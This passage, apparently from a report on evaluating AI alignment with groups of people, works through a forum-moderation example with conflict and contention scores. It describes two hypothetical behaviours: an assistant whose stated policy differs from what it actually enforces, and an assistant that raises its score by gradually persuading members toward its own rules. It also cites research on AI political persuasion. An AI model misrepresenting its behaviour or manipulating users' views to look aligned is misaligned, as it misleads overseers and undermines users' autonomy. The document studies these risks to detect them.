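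Simple choices between two options are enough if the options lie on a known line and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. On the earlier forum with groups of 50, 30 and 20, 80% prefer labelling a post to leaving it up, and 50% prefer removing it to labelling it. The difference, 30%, is the share whose first choice is labelling. But this shortcut requires that nobody ranks labelling last, which is a strong assumption when the aim is to find out how people disagree.

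These numbers also depend on people answering truthfully and without mistakes, so evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms suggests treating them as minimums. They don't cover the polarization index based on Kemeny distances, which needs full rankings.

### What the system is aiming at

The system's goal is the hardest input to obtain. An evaluator could take it from the developer's written rules or ask the system, but the rules and the system's answer may not match what the system does. Liu and colleagues found that language models' descriptions of opinion differ from their own answers in survey tests.

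Suppose the moderation assistant describes its policy as the compromise that has a conflict of 0.2 with each camp, but it applies the strict camp's rules to 80% of posts and the compromise to the rest. The system-to-people conflict is 0.2 for its stated policy and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 for its behaviour.

The owner can measure this score without knowing the goal behind the assistant's decisions, by taking a random sample of its real decisions and asking members how acceptable they find each one. A sample can easily miss rare behaviour. If the assistant does something outrageous once in 10,000 posts, a sample of 200 decisions has a 98% chance of not including it. The contention score requires more than a sample of decisions because it also compares the system's goal with other systems' goals, and two systems that make the same decisions today can have different reasons that will lead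 to different decisions later.

### When the system changes what people want

An assistant can also improve its score by changing its users' views. For example, it could always enforce strict rules on the two-camp forum and gradually persuade lenient members to support them.

| Members who now want strict rules | Contention score among members | Conflict with members' current goals | Conflict with members' original goals |
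|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.505 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0.485 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.182 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

By the last row the forum looks harmonious and the assistant looks well aligned, though it hasn't changed a single decision.

Recent experiments show that language models can shift opinions this way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's agreement 2.9 percentage points further than reading a message it had written, a 41% larger effect. Those figures imply that the conversation shifted agreement by about 10 points in total. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on both what people did and what they said.

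Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to persuade, so their influence is presumably weaker, but it can work without being obvious. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that seemed neutral but framed issues around a value such as fiscal conservatism, and concluded that subtle framing can shift people's preferences about the US budget. It also describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models moved people towards the model's side, even against their own party's position, and noticing the bias did little to protect them.

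A change of mind can be an improvement. If lenient members learn that insults are driving people off the forum, their new opinion may be a better guide to what they want. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes testing for this by comparing opinion changes after a chat with a model to those in deliberative polls, where ordinary people receive balanced information and discuss an issue with each other. Changes in the same direction would suggest that the model informs people much as a good discussion does. The test depends on the quality of the polls, and it can't be used for the many subjects that have never had one.

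Opinions might also converge without anybody trying to persuade. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Responses from different models to the same request were typically 71% to 82% similar. The researchers worry that people who keep reading such similar answers will start to think alike, but they did not measure readers' opinions.

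An evaluator can guard against both effects by recording members' goals before the assistant is deployed and randomly choosing some members to go without it. If disagreement falls only among the users, the assistant is the likely cause. The owner should then report the assistant's conflict with people's original goals alongside its conflict with their current ones, and ask the members who changed their minds what convinced them.
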